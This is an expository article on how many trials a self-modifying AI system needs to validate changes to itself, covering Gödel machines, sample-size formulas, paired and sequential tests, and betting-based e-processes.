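# How Many Real-World Trials an AI System Needs to Validate Changes to Itself

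## Testing a self-modification instead of proving it

A self-modifying AI system can make lasting changes to whatever determines its own behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current AI agent as a foundation model, with its weights (the numbers learned in training), and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The paper counts an update as self-improvement only if the system's own activity brings it about and it outlasts the task at hand. Such an update could be a reworded instruction, a patch to the agent's code, a retrained set of weights or a new learning rule. Notes that an agent keeps for one job and then discards do not count.

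To decide whether to adopt a proposed change, the system can look for a proof that the change is an improvement, or it can try the change and measure what happens. Recent systems mostly measure. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a language model with fixed weights proposes small edits to its own harness (another word for the scaffold), and an evaluator runs the model on a benchmark to decide whether to keep each edit. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the paper concludes that self-improvement should rest on observed behaviour, not just on the model's reasons for finding an edit plausible. The statistical question of how much observed behaviour is enough arises only because proof is so rarely possible.

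### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out what deciding on self-modifications by proof would involve. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts that run side by side. Bas Steunebrink, who was building one when Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, called the parts the solver and the searcher. The solver does the useful work, while the searcher looks for beneficial changes to any part of the software, including itself.

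The initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment so far as anyone knows it, and a utility function. In the standard case utility at time t is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the machine's life ends at time T:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates rewriting programs together with attempted proofs about them. It may execute a rewrite only after proving that switching to it at a stated moment yields higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing the search. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The proof also accounts for every later modification that the rewrite prepares for. In a relaxed variant, the machine may switch once it has proved that the change will not make things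 worse.

Schmidhuber wanted proofs to reduce the time spent on trials. Levin's universal search, an older method, finds programs by running them and checking their output, which works when checking is quick. An agent that collects reward over a single unrepeatable life has no quick check, because it learns a program's value only when that life ends. It could test one program, but it would have no time left to use the result.

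### Where the difficulty lies

Randomness does not rule out formal proof, although it is commonly given as the reason nobody uses Gödel machines. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes replacing the proofs with statistical tests, describes them as "unattainable in stochastic, high-dimensional settings", and this could easily be read as making the same claim. But a Gödel machine can prove exact theorems about uncertain events. Its utility function is already an expected value, and its environment axioms may leave the true probability distribution unknown and specify only a set to which it belongs. One of Schmidhuber's sample theorems states that, given certain bits in the machine's present state and input, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps with probability above 998/1000. He also extends the scheme to unreliable hardware, where the theorems themselves hold only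 with some probability.

The Gödel machine also allows experiments. It can prove that running one has positive expected value, even though the result may later favour the old behaviour. It can also add its observed inputs and stored values to a proof as theorems without deriving them, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

Proving that a self-modification helps is hard because it requires an adequate model of the world and then a proof within that model. To build such a model for a new prompt, someone would have to write axioms for the requests that users will send and for the way a very large network responds to altered text. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. A testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the underlying model was trained.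 Steunebrink made the general point to the Future of Life Institute that designers can neither fully describe the environment nor foresee which environments the agent will meet. If the axioms are false, a change can be harmful despite a valid proof that it helps.

If the axioms are right, some proofs are easy. To show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install, the machine only has to establish which option has the higher utility, without computing either value. Changes to learned behaviour rarely allow such a simple comparison. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because no proof exists or because it lacks the time or memory to find one. Steunebrink added that the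 prover is part of the code it reasons about, and that this code is running while it does so. He also mentioned Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. A machine that has to approve a successor with the same proof system will therefore struggle to establish that the successor's proofs are sound.

No implementation has overcome these problems. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* reported that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist, and in 2013 Steunebrink still described his own as under construction. Steunebrink (2017) instead recommended making self-modifications small, tentative and revertible, and rating them over time, without proving anything about them. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) calls this approach experience-based AI. Schmidhuber had used a similar method before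 the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm periodically undid self-modifications that were not followed by a lasting acceleration of reward.

Trials remove the need for axioms about everything. Unlike a proof from true axioms, however, a run of lucky trials can lead to a false conclusion.

### The vocabulary of a test

The *incumbent* is the version of the system now in use, and the *candidate* is the proposed modified version. A *trial* is one run of either version on one task or episode, and it yields a score. On a task with a right answer, the score may be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *gain*, written Δ, is the candidate's true expected score minus the incumbent's. Testers cannot observe Δ directly, so they estimate it from average scores over a finite number of trials. These estimates vary around the true value, and they vary more when there are fewer trials.

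An *acceptance rule* determines from the trial results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. One example, though a poor one, is to adopt the candidate if its average is higher. A *false acceptance* is the adoption of a candidate whose true gain is zero or negative. Counting a gain of exactly zero as an error is slightly stricter than the standard of the relaxed Gödel machine, which may adopt a harmless change. This is reasonable for a system that will keep modifying itself, since useless changes pile up and each makes the next version harder to understand.

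*Power* is the probability that a test accepts a candidate with a given true gain. It depends on the size of the gain, so a test with high power for a gain of ten percentage points may have very little for a gain of one. We need both the power and the false acceptance rate to judge a test, because a rule that accepts everything has full power and a rule that accepts nothing makes no false acceptances.

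### What a trial certifies

Test results that look alike can support conclusions about very different things. A modest conclusion is about one fixed version of the system, with its code, weights and prompts frozen. Each task is then a trial, and the conclusion applies to that version on tasks like those tested.

A candidate may instead be a procedure that produces versions, such as a new learning rule or training recipe. Suppose a system retrains itself once under a new recipe and runs the resulting network on ten thousand tasks. The results measure that network's performance precisely but provide very little evidence about the recipe, because a different random seed (the starting number for the random choices made in training) would have produced a different network. Each trial of the recipe is therefore a whole training run. In their image-classification experiments, Wu and colleagues trained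 networks under the incumbent and candidate recipes from up to 30 matching seeds and treated each pair of training runs as one observation. Counting test images as trials would have greatly overstated the amount of evidence.

The most ambitious goal is to certify a system's whole future, including its later self-modifications. The Gödel machine's theorem does this by construction. A benchmark score doesn't, and there is evidence that this matters in practice. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied family trees of coding agents that edit their own code. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity, roughly, as the expected performance of the best agent among it and its descendants when the search ends. The benchmark-based measures that guided two earlier methods correlated only weakly with this quantity, at between 0.27 and 0.44, so a mediocre agent can have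 excellent descendants. An estimate that pooled the results of all an agent's descendants correlated more strongly, at 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other.

Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem needs strong assumptions: only the final agent's performance counts, proofs use no budget, each self-modification uses exactly one unit of budget, and trials are repeatable, meaning that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the trial happens or what came before. The last assumption removes the single-life constraint that made testing so unattractive to Schmidhuber.

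Even a conclusion about present ability can become less reliable when a system keeps generating new versions to test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on validation data is not sufficient unless the set of versions the system could reach stays bounded relative to the data available. So a test can establish that this version is better on these tasks without showing whether the procedure that produced it is better or whether later versions built from it will be better.

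### Where the trials take place

The cheapest trials use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method. A failure harms nobody, and the tester can reset everything and give both versions the same tasks. The main expense is computation. Zhang and colleagues found full benchmark runs so expensive that they started each new agent on only ten tasks. They also state a key assumption, that better benchmark scores indicate better coding ability and therefore better ability to self-modify. *Self-Harness* lists its restriction to fixed benchmarks as a limitation.

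A simulator is an artificial environment that responds to what the system does, such as a physics program for a robot or a set of scripted customers for a sales agent. It can supply as many episodes as the computing budget allows, including situations that come up once a year in reality. But its results depend on how accurately its builders modelled the world. If simulated customers are more patient than real ones, a million simulated conversations will give a precise but wrong estimate of the gain, because more trials reduce random error but not errors in the model.

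Real-world trials use the tasks that the system actually has to do, so they come closest to measuring the gain that matters, at least while conditions stay the same. But their failures do real harm, such as a failed order or a broken machine, and results arrive only as fast as events unfold. While the weaker version handles real tasks, the system also loses the extra reward that the better version would have earned (statisticians call the expected total of this loss regret). The tester usually can't run both versions on the same task, because once the current version has settled a customer's complaint, the candidate can't be tested on it.

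### A running example

Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 70% of tasks and the candidate on 72%, so the true gain is Δ = 0.02, or two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a single edit to a system that already works fairly well could plausibly produce a gain of this size. If both versions attempted every task, their results would divide as follows.

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails | Total |
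|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent succeeds | 66% | 4% | 70% |
| Incumbent fails | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

On 90% of tasks, both versions succeed or both fail, so these tasks don't show which version is better. The remaining 10% are *discordant pairs*, tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. The candidate wins on 6% of all tasks and loses on 4%, and this difference is its entire gain of two percentage points.

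The tester doesn't know any of these percentages and has to choose an acceptance rule in advance. In this example, the rule allows a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The test is one-sided, so rejecting a candidate doesn't show that it is worse than the incumbent. The rule is also designed for 80% power, which means that a candidate with the gain in the table would be accepted four times out of five.

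Suppose the tester applies the naive rule to 100 tasks, having both versions attempt each task and adopting the candidate if it solves more of them. On average, the candidate will solve two more tasks than the incumbent, but the standard deviation of that difference is √(100 × (0.10 − 0.02²)), or about 3.2 tasks. By the usual normal approximation, the candidate comes out ahead about 68% of the time, ties about 10% of the time and falls behind in the rest. That is short of the 80% target, though perhaps not disastrously. The false acceptance rate is much worse. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, winning 5% of tasks and losing 5%, the tester will still adopt it about 44% of the time, nearly nine times the rate they were prepared to allow.

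## How many trials one comparison needs

The naive rule adopted a useless candidate 44% of the time because any lead was enough to win. To lower that rate to 5%, the tester has to require a lead that chance seldom produces and run enough trials for a real gain to produce that lead reliably.

### Deriving the number

The difference D is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's in one comparison, and it has mean Δ and variance σ². The average of n independent differences also has mean Δ, but its standard deviation, called the standard error, is σ/√n. When n is large, this average closely follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

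Suppose the candidate is no better, so that Δ = 0. The average then exceeds z_α × σ/√n with probability α, where z_α is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction α of the area above it. The tester sets the bar there. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645. A candidate with a true gain of Δ clears this bar with probability 1 − β if Δ lies z_β standard errors above it, and for 80% power (β = 20%) z_β is 0.842. Together the two conditions require Δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√n, which gives

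n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

The first factor reflects how reliable the test has to be. It equals 6.18 for a 5% false acceptance rate and 80% power. Cutting the false acceptance rate fiftyfold, to 0.1%, raises the factor to only 15.5, which means 2.5 times as many trials. The number of trials is also proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many trials, because the standard error must also be half as large and it shrinks only with the square root of n.

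In the running example, suppose the tester randomly assigns each task to one version or the other. A right-or-wrong score with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of the two versions add up, so σ² = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.4116. The formula then gives about 6,360 trials of each version. If both versions attempt the same tasks instead, D is +1 on 6% of them, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so about 1,540 pairs are enough.

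| True gain | Separate tasks: trials of each version | Same tasks: pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (70% to 80%) | 230 | 105 |
| 2 points (70% to 72%) | 6,360 | 1,540 |
| 1 point (70% to 71%) | 25,700 | 5,560 |

The right-hand column assumes that the candidate always loses 4% of tasks to the incumbent and wins enough others to make up the gain.

The tester doesn't know Δ in advance, so has to plan for the smallest gain worth having. If the true gain is one point, a test planned for two will detect it only a little over a third of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language models, but with a two-sided test. That test can also detect harm, and it needs 27% more trials at the same 5% level. In his example, detecting a three-point gap between two models takes 969 questions.

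### Running both versions on the same tasks

When each version gets its own tasks, one may get easier tasks by chance. Pairing removes this difference by giving both versions the same tasks. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. In the example, the covariance is 0.66 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.156, so pairing lowers the variance by 0.312, from 0.4116 to 0.0996.

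Real systems usually save less. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired variance tends to be close to p(1 − p), about half the unpaired figure. At a success rate of 70% this comes to 0.21, and the test in the example would need about 3,250 pairs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving on 40 comparisons between open models, where pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

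The running example is therefore a favourable case. A language model usually samples its answers at random, so even one version run twice on the same tasks will get different results on some of them. Two versions that differ on only 10% of tasks must be closely related and fairly repeatable.

Pairing saves no trials if the two versions' successes are unrelated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that pairing can be worse than not pairing if the results are negatively correlated. That could happen if a candidate solved the incumbent's hard tasks at the expense of its easy ones. Testers can also underestimate how many pairs they need. Comparing success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 takes 1,028 pairs. Kotawala shows that with three of five common formulas and calculators, multiplying the unpaired answer by one minus the correlation,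 which seems natural, gives only 515.

### Repeated runs, predictions and clusters

Averaging several runs on each task reduces the noise from a version's own randomness, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang found that the noise from a version's own randomness is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models with success rates near 50% must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one averaged over many runs.

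Repeating runs on each task reduces the number of tasks needed, but may well increase the total number of runs. Suppose 70% of the variance in the running example came from run-to-run chance. With five runs of each version per task, the tester would need about 680 tasks instead of 1,540, but the total number of runs would rise from about 3,080 to 6,800. A new task is always at least as informative as a repeat, so repeats make sense when tasks are scarce and runs are cheap.

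Miller warns against lowering the model's sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to make repeats agree. This changes the system under test, and it can turn run-to-run noise into differences between tasks, which averaging over repeats cannot remove. In his true-or-false example, the irreducible variance triples.

In real use, where only one version can handle each customer, the tester can recover part of the benefit of pairing by covariate adjustment. Before the trial, the tester predicts each task's score from known facts, such as the task's type, its length or the customer's history, and then compares how far each version's scores exceed the predictions. If the predictions explain 30% of the variance in scores, the number of trials needed falls by 30%, from 6,360 of each version to about 4,450. The comparison is fair even if the predictions are poor,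 as long as they use nothing that the choice of version could have influenced.

A comparison needs more trials when its tasks are clustered, because ten variants of one maths problem provide less information than ten unrelated problems. If tasks come in groups of m and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the *design effect*. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on a benchmark built from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates.

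That figure concerns the score of a single model. A paired test depends instead on the correlation between the *differences*, which Kotawala found to be tiny for most neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, with a median of 0.001. But in one pairing, the 6.6-point gap came largely from particular subjects, and the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. A self-modification that adds a tool for one kind of job is likely to resemble this case, because its successes will be concentrated in jobs of that kind.

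### Guarantees that hold for any number of trials

The derivation relied on the normal curve, which is only an approximation. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a single model answering 100 questions and found that error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The error bars were less reliable on smaller sets of questions, and a model that answers every question correctly gets an error bar of zero width.

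Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation. For independent differences between −1 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its true mean by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/2), whatever n is and however the differences are distributed. Setting this equal to α puts the bar at √(2 ln(1/α)/n). Requiring the candidate to clear it with probability 1 − β gives

n = (2/Δ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

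For the running example, this comes to about 45,000 pairs, 29 times the earlier figure. A factor of ten comes from allowing for the largest possible variance, 1, when the actual variance is 0.0996. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from the inequality's loose bound on the tails of the distribution. In exchange, the tester doesn't need to estimate the variance, and the guarantee covers partial credit as well as right-or-wrong scores. Wu and colleagues, who give this formula, stress that the number is sufficient for this particular test but isn't a minimum for every test.

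For right-or-wrong scores, an exact test gives a guarantee with far fewer trials. If the candidate is no better, it wins each discordant pair with probability at most one half, so the tester can calculate the exact probability of a lead as large as the one observed. In Kotawala's simulations this test had a median power of 76%, against 79% for the version based on the normal distribution. Wu and colleagues used it to decide on two successive changes to an image classifier, with 25,000 pairs each. The first candidate won 3,941 discordant pairs and lost 954, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better in development, but it won 401 and lost 405 and was rejected. Because the versions disagreed on only 3% of images, the test would have detected a true gain of 0.43 points about nine times in ten, so the rejection is evidence against a gain that large.

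### Heavy-tailed scores

Scores confined to a fixed range always have a finite variance. Money earned per order and hours spent per repair may have no natural limit, and a few extreme cases can dominate their average. The normal curve then approximates the distribution of the average accurately only after very many trials.

In the worst cases the variance is infinite. This happens, for example, when the chance of a score above x falls off like x^(−a), with a between 1 and 2. The average over n trials still converges to the true mean, but its error shrinks only like n^(−(1 − 1/a)). For a = 1.5 that is n^(−1/3), so detecting a gain half as large takes eight times as many trials.

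A common remedy is the *median of means*, which splits the trials into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so that a few extreme blocks can't move the result far. This gives a guarantee of the same form as Hoeffding's, up to a constant factor, as long as the variance is finite, even if the scores have no limit. No method can restore the square-root rate in general when the variance is infinite.

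Wu and colleagues note that capping extreme scores can change the sign of the mean. If a candidate earns $1 more than the incumbent on 999 orders out of 1,000 and loses $2,000 on the other, its average gain is about −$1 per order. With losses capped at $100, the average appears to be about +$0.90.

### Why no test escapes the inverse-square law

To see whether a better test could use far fewer trials, consider two possible worlds. In world P, the candidate is no better than the incumbent, winning 5% of tasks and losing 5%. In world Q, it is the candidate from the running example, winning 6% and losing 4%. Given the results of n pairs, any test must either accept or reject the candidate. It makes an error if it accepts the candidate in P or rejects it in Q.

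The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It is the average evidence for P over Q, on a logarithmic scale, that one trial supplies when P is true. It is zero for identical distributions and adds up over independent trials. Here it equals 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.06) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.04), or 0.00204 per pair. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this into a limit on every test:

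P(accept) + Q(reject) ≥ ½ × exp(−n × KL(P, Q))

For any set of results, the test gives the wrong answer in one of the two worlds, so its two error probabilities add up to at least the sum of min(P, Q) over all sets of results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at least half the square of Σ√(PQ). By Jensen's inequality, Σ√(PQ) is at least exp(−½ × n × KL(P, Q)). Squaring and halving this gives the result, that the two error probabilities add up to at least ½ × exp(−n × KL(P, Q)).

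The tester allows errors of 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.25, so n must be at least ln 2/0.00204, or about 340 pairs. When the gain is small compared with the noise, the divergence is close to Δ²/(2σ²), and the bound becomes

n ≥ (2σ²/Δ²) × ln(1/(2(α + β)))

This bound has the same σ²/Δ² factor as the sample-size formula but a smaller constant, which is loose. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of two fully specified hypotheses compares how probable each makes the data. By the normal approximation, even this test needs about 1,540 pairs, so the simple paired test is about as good as any fixed-length test can be. Tests that stop early can lower the average number of trials, but that average still grows as 1/Δ².

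Wu and colleagues encountered this limit in a simulation where each observation was +1 or −1 and the true gain was 0.10. Their acceptance rule could use at most 512 observations and had to keep the false acceptance rate to about 0.05%. It detected the gain 4.6% of the time. A better rule would have detected it more often, but no rule could have done so more than 14.6% of the time under the same constraints.

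The law assumes a fixed noise level. If a change never spoils a task that already worked, the noise shrinks along with the gain, and the required number of trials grows only like 1/Δ. A candidate that won 2% of tasks and lost none would need about 335 pairs in an exact test, because five wins without a loss are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that wins and losses are equally likely. Testers can't count on this with a learned system, where an edit that fixes some tasks often breaks others, but it is a good reason to prefer changes with narrow effects.

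### Accepting a candidate that is no worse

Some modifications aim at something other than a higher score. A candidate may be cheaper to run or easier to inspect, and the tester only wants to know that it hasn't become much worse. A *non-inferiority test* asks whether the gain lies above −m, where m is the largest loss the tester will tolerate. The bar moves down by m, and the formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / (Δ + m)²

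With a margin of two points, the running candidate needs about 385 pairs, since its true gain is four points above the limit. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent needs about 1,550. A margin of half a point would raise that to nearly 25,000, so showing that a change does almost no harm can take more pairs than showing that another change helps.

A non-inferiority test can, by design, accept a version slightly worse than its predecessor, which counts as a false acceptance under the definition used here. These losses can add up over a series of changes. If each version may score up to two points below its predecessor, ten successive replacements could lose twenty points even if every test works as intended. Wu and colleagues cite work on medical prediction software that calls this *bio-creep*. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference version, as well as with the current version,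 limits the total loss.

### What common test sets can detect

Some well-known benchmarks have thousands of questions, but many of the newer, more specialised ones have far fewer than 1,540 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues list AIME (15 mathematics competition problems), MLE-bench (75 machine-learning contests) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs). Good tasks are expensive, and the researchers put the cost of one set of 510 annotated legal contracts at around $2 million.

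On 500 tasks, the paired test has 80% power to detect a gain of 3.5 points if the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, and 5.1 points if they disagree on 21%, as Wang's rule would suggest. On 100 tasks, the figures are 7.6 and 11 points. The example candidate, with its two-point gain, would pass about 40% of the time on 500 tasks. On 40 tasks, it would pass an exact test only about 2% of the time, because the versions would disagree on four tasks on average and the candidate needs at least five disagreements, all of them wins. Zhang and colleagues first tried each new coding agent on ten tasks, which is enough to weed out broken agents but not to confirm small improvements.

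*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) includes this calculation for its own experiments, which used 60 tasks per benchmark to test controllers meant to make agents more reliable. If a controller truly improved 5% of tasks, the experiments would have detected the improvement 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. Both figures assume the favourable case in which the controller never causes a failure on a task the agent would otherwise have completed.

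The choice of tasks can make the score from a small set even less precise. Qiu found that a system's score on 40 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If all 40 tasks come from two software projects, the score is only about as precise as one from 26 random tasks.

Larger benchmarks help, but even a large one can still be too small to detect a small gap reliably. Among Kotawala's 40 comparisons, all seven with a gap of two points or less had under 80% power to detect a gap of that size, including one that used 10,042 questions. Every comparison with a gap above five points had at least 80% power. Testers can sometimes run only part of a benchmark, but how much they need to run varies. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see how soon a partial run supports the full run's conclusions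 about which agent is better. Under the strictest threshold, the agent benchmarks AppWorld and tau-bench needed only 15% and 25% of their tasks, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. Even then, a partial run only reproduces the full benchmark's conclusion, which may be wrong.

A small test also exaggerates the gains it accepts. On 100 tasks with 10% disagreement, a candidate must lead by about 5.2 points to be accepted. A candidate with a true gain of two points can pass only if its measured gain is more than twice that, so a system that logs its accepted scores as progress will overestimate how fast it is improving.

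## Stopping a test as soon as the evidence suffices

In the running example, the fixed-length test uses 1,540 pairs for every candidate. A very large improvement, or a change that breaks half the tasks, would be clear within the first few dozen pairs. The tester could save most of the remaining trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are convincing, but this is safe only if the acceptance rule is designed for it.

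### Why repeated checking inflates false acceptance

Suppose the tester checks the fixed-length test after every 100 pairs and adopts the candidate the first time its lead is significant at the 5% level. A candidate that is no better than the current system then has about fifteen chances to pass by luck. These chances overlap because each check includes all the earlier data, but the overall probability of a false pass still grows with every check. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for a test with a nominal 5% error rate and equally spaced checks. The real error rate is 14.2% after five checks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

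With unlimited looks, the chance that a useless candidate passes at some point reaches 100%. If its lead is a random walk whose steps are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the lead keeps returning to heights close to √(2σ² t ln ln t), where t is the number of steps so far. The 5% bar is 1.645 × σ√t. Since ln ln t grows without limit, however slowly, the lead will eventually clear this bar, or one set at any other fixed number of standard errors. The statistician Francis Anscombe called testing until the result clears the bar "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

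People often do this in good faith. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant. It also quotes the lead author of a famous study of "power posing", who later disavowed its conclusion. Her team had checked the effect after each small group of subjects, which seemed at the time like a way to save money. Lindon, who works on experiments at Netflix, expects autonomous AI agents to unintentionally recreate the problem because they optimise for finding an answer.

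The tester can compensate by using a stricter threshold at every look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's 1974 calculation that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method instead sets a very strict threshold early and a nearly normal one at the end. For three looks and a two-sided test, the thresholds are 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 standard errors. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, this method kept the error rate near its target, and one interim look increased the maximum sample size by only 0.4% to 3.8%.

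These methods require the tester to schedule each look at the data. A refinement called alpha spending lets the tester change the schedule, but only if the decision to look doesn't depend on the results so far. That condition is awkward for an automated system that scores every trial as it comes in, and for the canary tests that Lindon describes. In those tests, a company sends new software to a small random group of devices and monitors them continuously so that it can withdraw a bad release quickly.

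### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test that checks the evidence after every observation. Wald had described the test in a 1943 report, which was restricted because the US National Defense Research Committee thought the test useful enough to keep from the enemy.

The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the candidate has the planned gain, divided by their probability if it is no better. In the running example, only discordant pairs change this ratio. A candidate with the planned gain wins 60% of them, and a useless one wins 50%. Each win therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The ratio starts at 1, and the tester continues until it leaves the interval between two limits:

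accept when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16

reject when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 = 0.21

Any sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 16 times as probable with the gain as without it. So if the test accepts a real gain 80% of the time, it accepts a useless candidate at most 80%/16 = 5% of the time. The same argument applied to rejections gives the lower limit. The formulas are slightly approximate because the ratio usually ends a little past a limit rather than exactly on it.

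The logarithm of the ratio is a random walk, so the test's expected length is the walk's average end point divided by its average step. If the gain is real, the average step is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201. The walk ends at ln 16 in 80% of cases and at ln 0.21 in the rest, so its average end point is 1.91. The expected length is then 95 discordant pairs, or about 950 pairs in all. If the candidate is useless, the average step is −0.0204 and the average end point is −1.34, which gives about 660 pairs. The test needs 38% fewer trials than the fixed test for a good candidate and 57% fewer for a useless one. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low has a shorter average length in either case.

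These are averages, and individual tests vary widely. When the gain is real, nearly one test in five runs past 1,540 pairs. The test also takes longer when the true gain falls between the two hypotheses, a case the optimality theorem doesn't cover. With a true gain of one point and the same 10% disagreement, the ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall, and the test averages about 1,060 pairs.

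Accepting a change early also exaggerates its gain, as small tests do. A candidate that passes after 49 discordant pairs must have won 34 of them and lost 15. Those 49 come from about 490 pairs in total, so the measured gain is nearly four points, twice the true gain.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test has an equivalent in gambling, which makes it easier to see why the tester may stop at any time. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at even odds that the candidate will win the next discordant pair. If the gambler stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth each time, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ. Tied tasks leave it unchanged. With λ = 0.2, two wins raise the wealth to 1.2 and then 1.44, and a loss then reduces it to 1.152.

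If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each discordant pair with probability at most one half, so no way of betting on it produces an expected profit. Jordan's *Foreword* to a 2026 issue of ERCIM News on these methods compares this to a casino where the odds are against the gambler. If the candidate is better, a sensible gambler's wealth grows exponentially in the long run. The wealth therefore measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate is no better.

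*Ville's inequality* limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich. For a useless candidate,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler leaves as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Choosing when to leave can't make a fair game profitable, so their expected wealth on leaving is at most 1. If they had more than a 1/20 chance of reaching 20, their expected wealth would exceed 1. A tester who accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false acceptance. This limit holds however often the tester looks at the results, so they can check after each pair, pause and resume, or stop because money has run out.

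Statisticians call a wealth process of this kind an *e-process*. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time. The gambler can change the fraction staked from pair to pair, as long as they fix it before seeing the next result.

The stake determines how fast the wealth grows. If the candidate wins a fraction p of discordant pairs, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

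g(λ) = p × ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − λ)

per discordant pair. This is largest at λ = 2p − 1, which is 0.2 in the running example. The wealth then moves by factors of 1.2 and 0.8, exactly like Wald's likelihood ratio. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this holds generally, because the likelihood ratio is the fastest-growing bet against one fully specified hypothesis when another is true.

At the best stake, the wealth takes an average of ln 20/0.0201, or about 150 discordant pairs, to reach 20, which means about 1,500 pairs in all. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test certain to accept a real gain eventually has an average length of at least ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the divergence is the same 0.0201 per discordant pair, so no such test can average fewer than about 150 discordant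 pairs.

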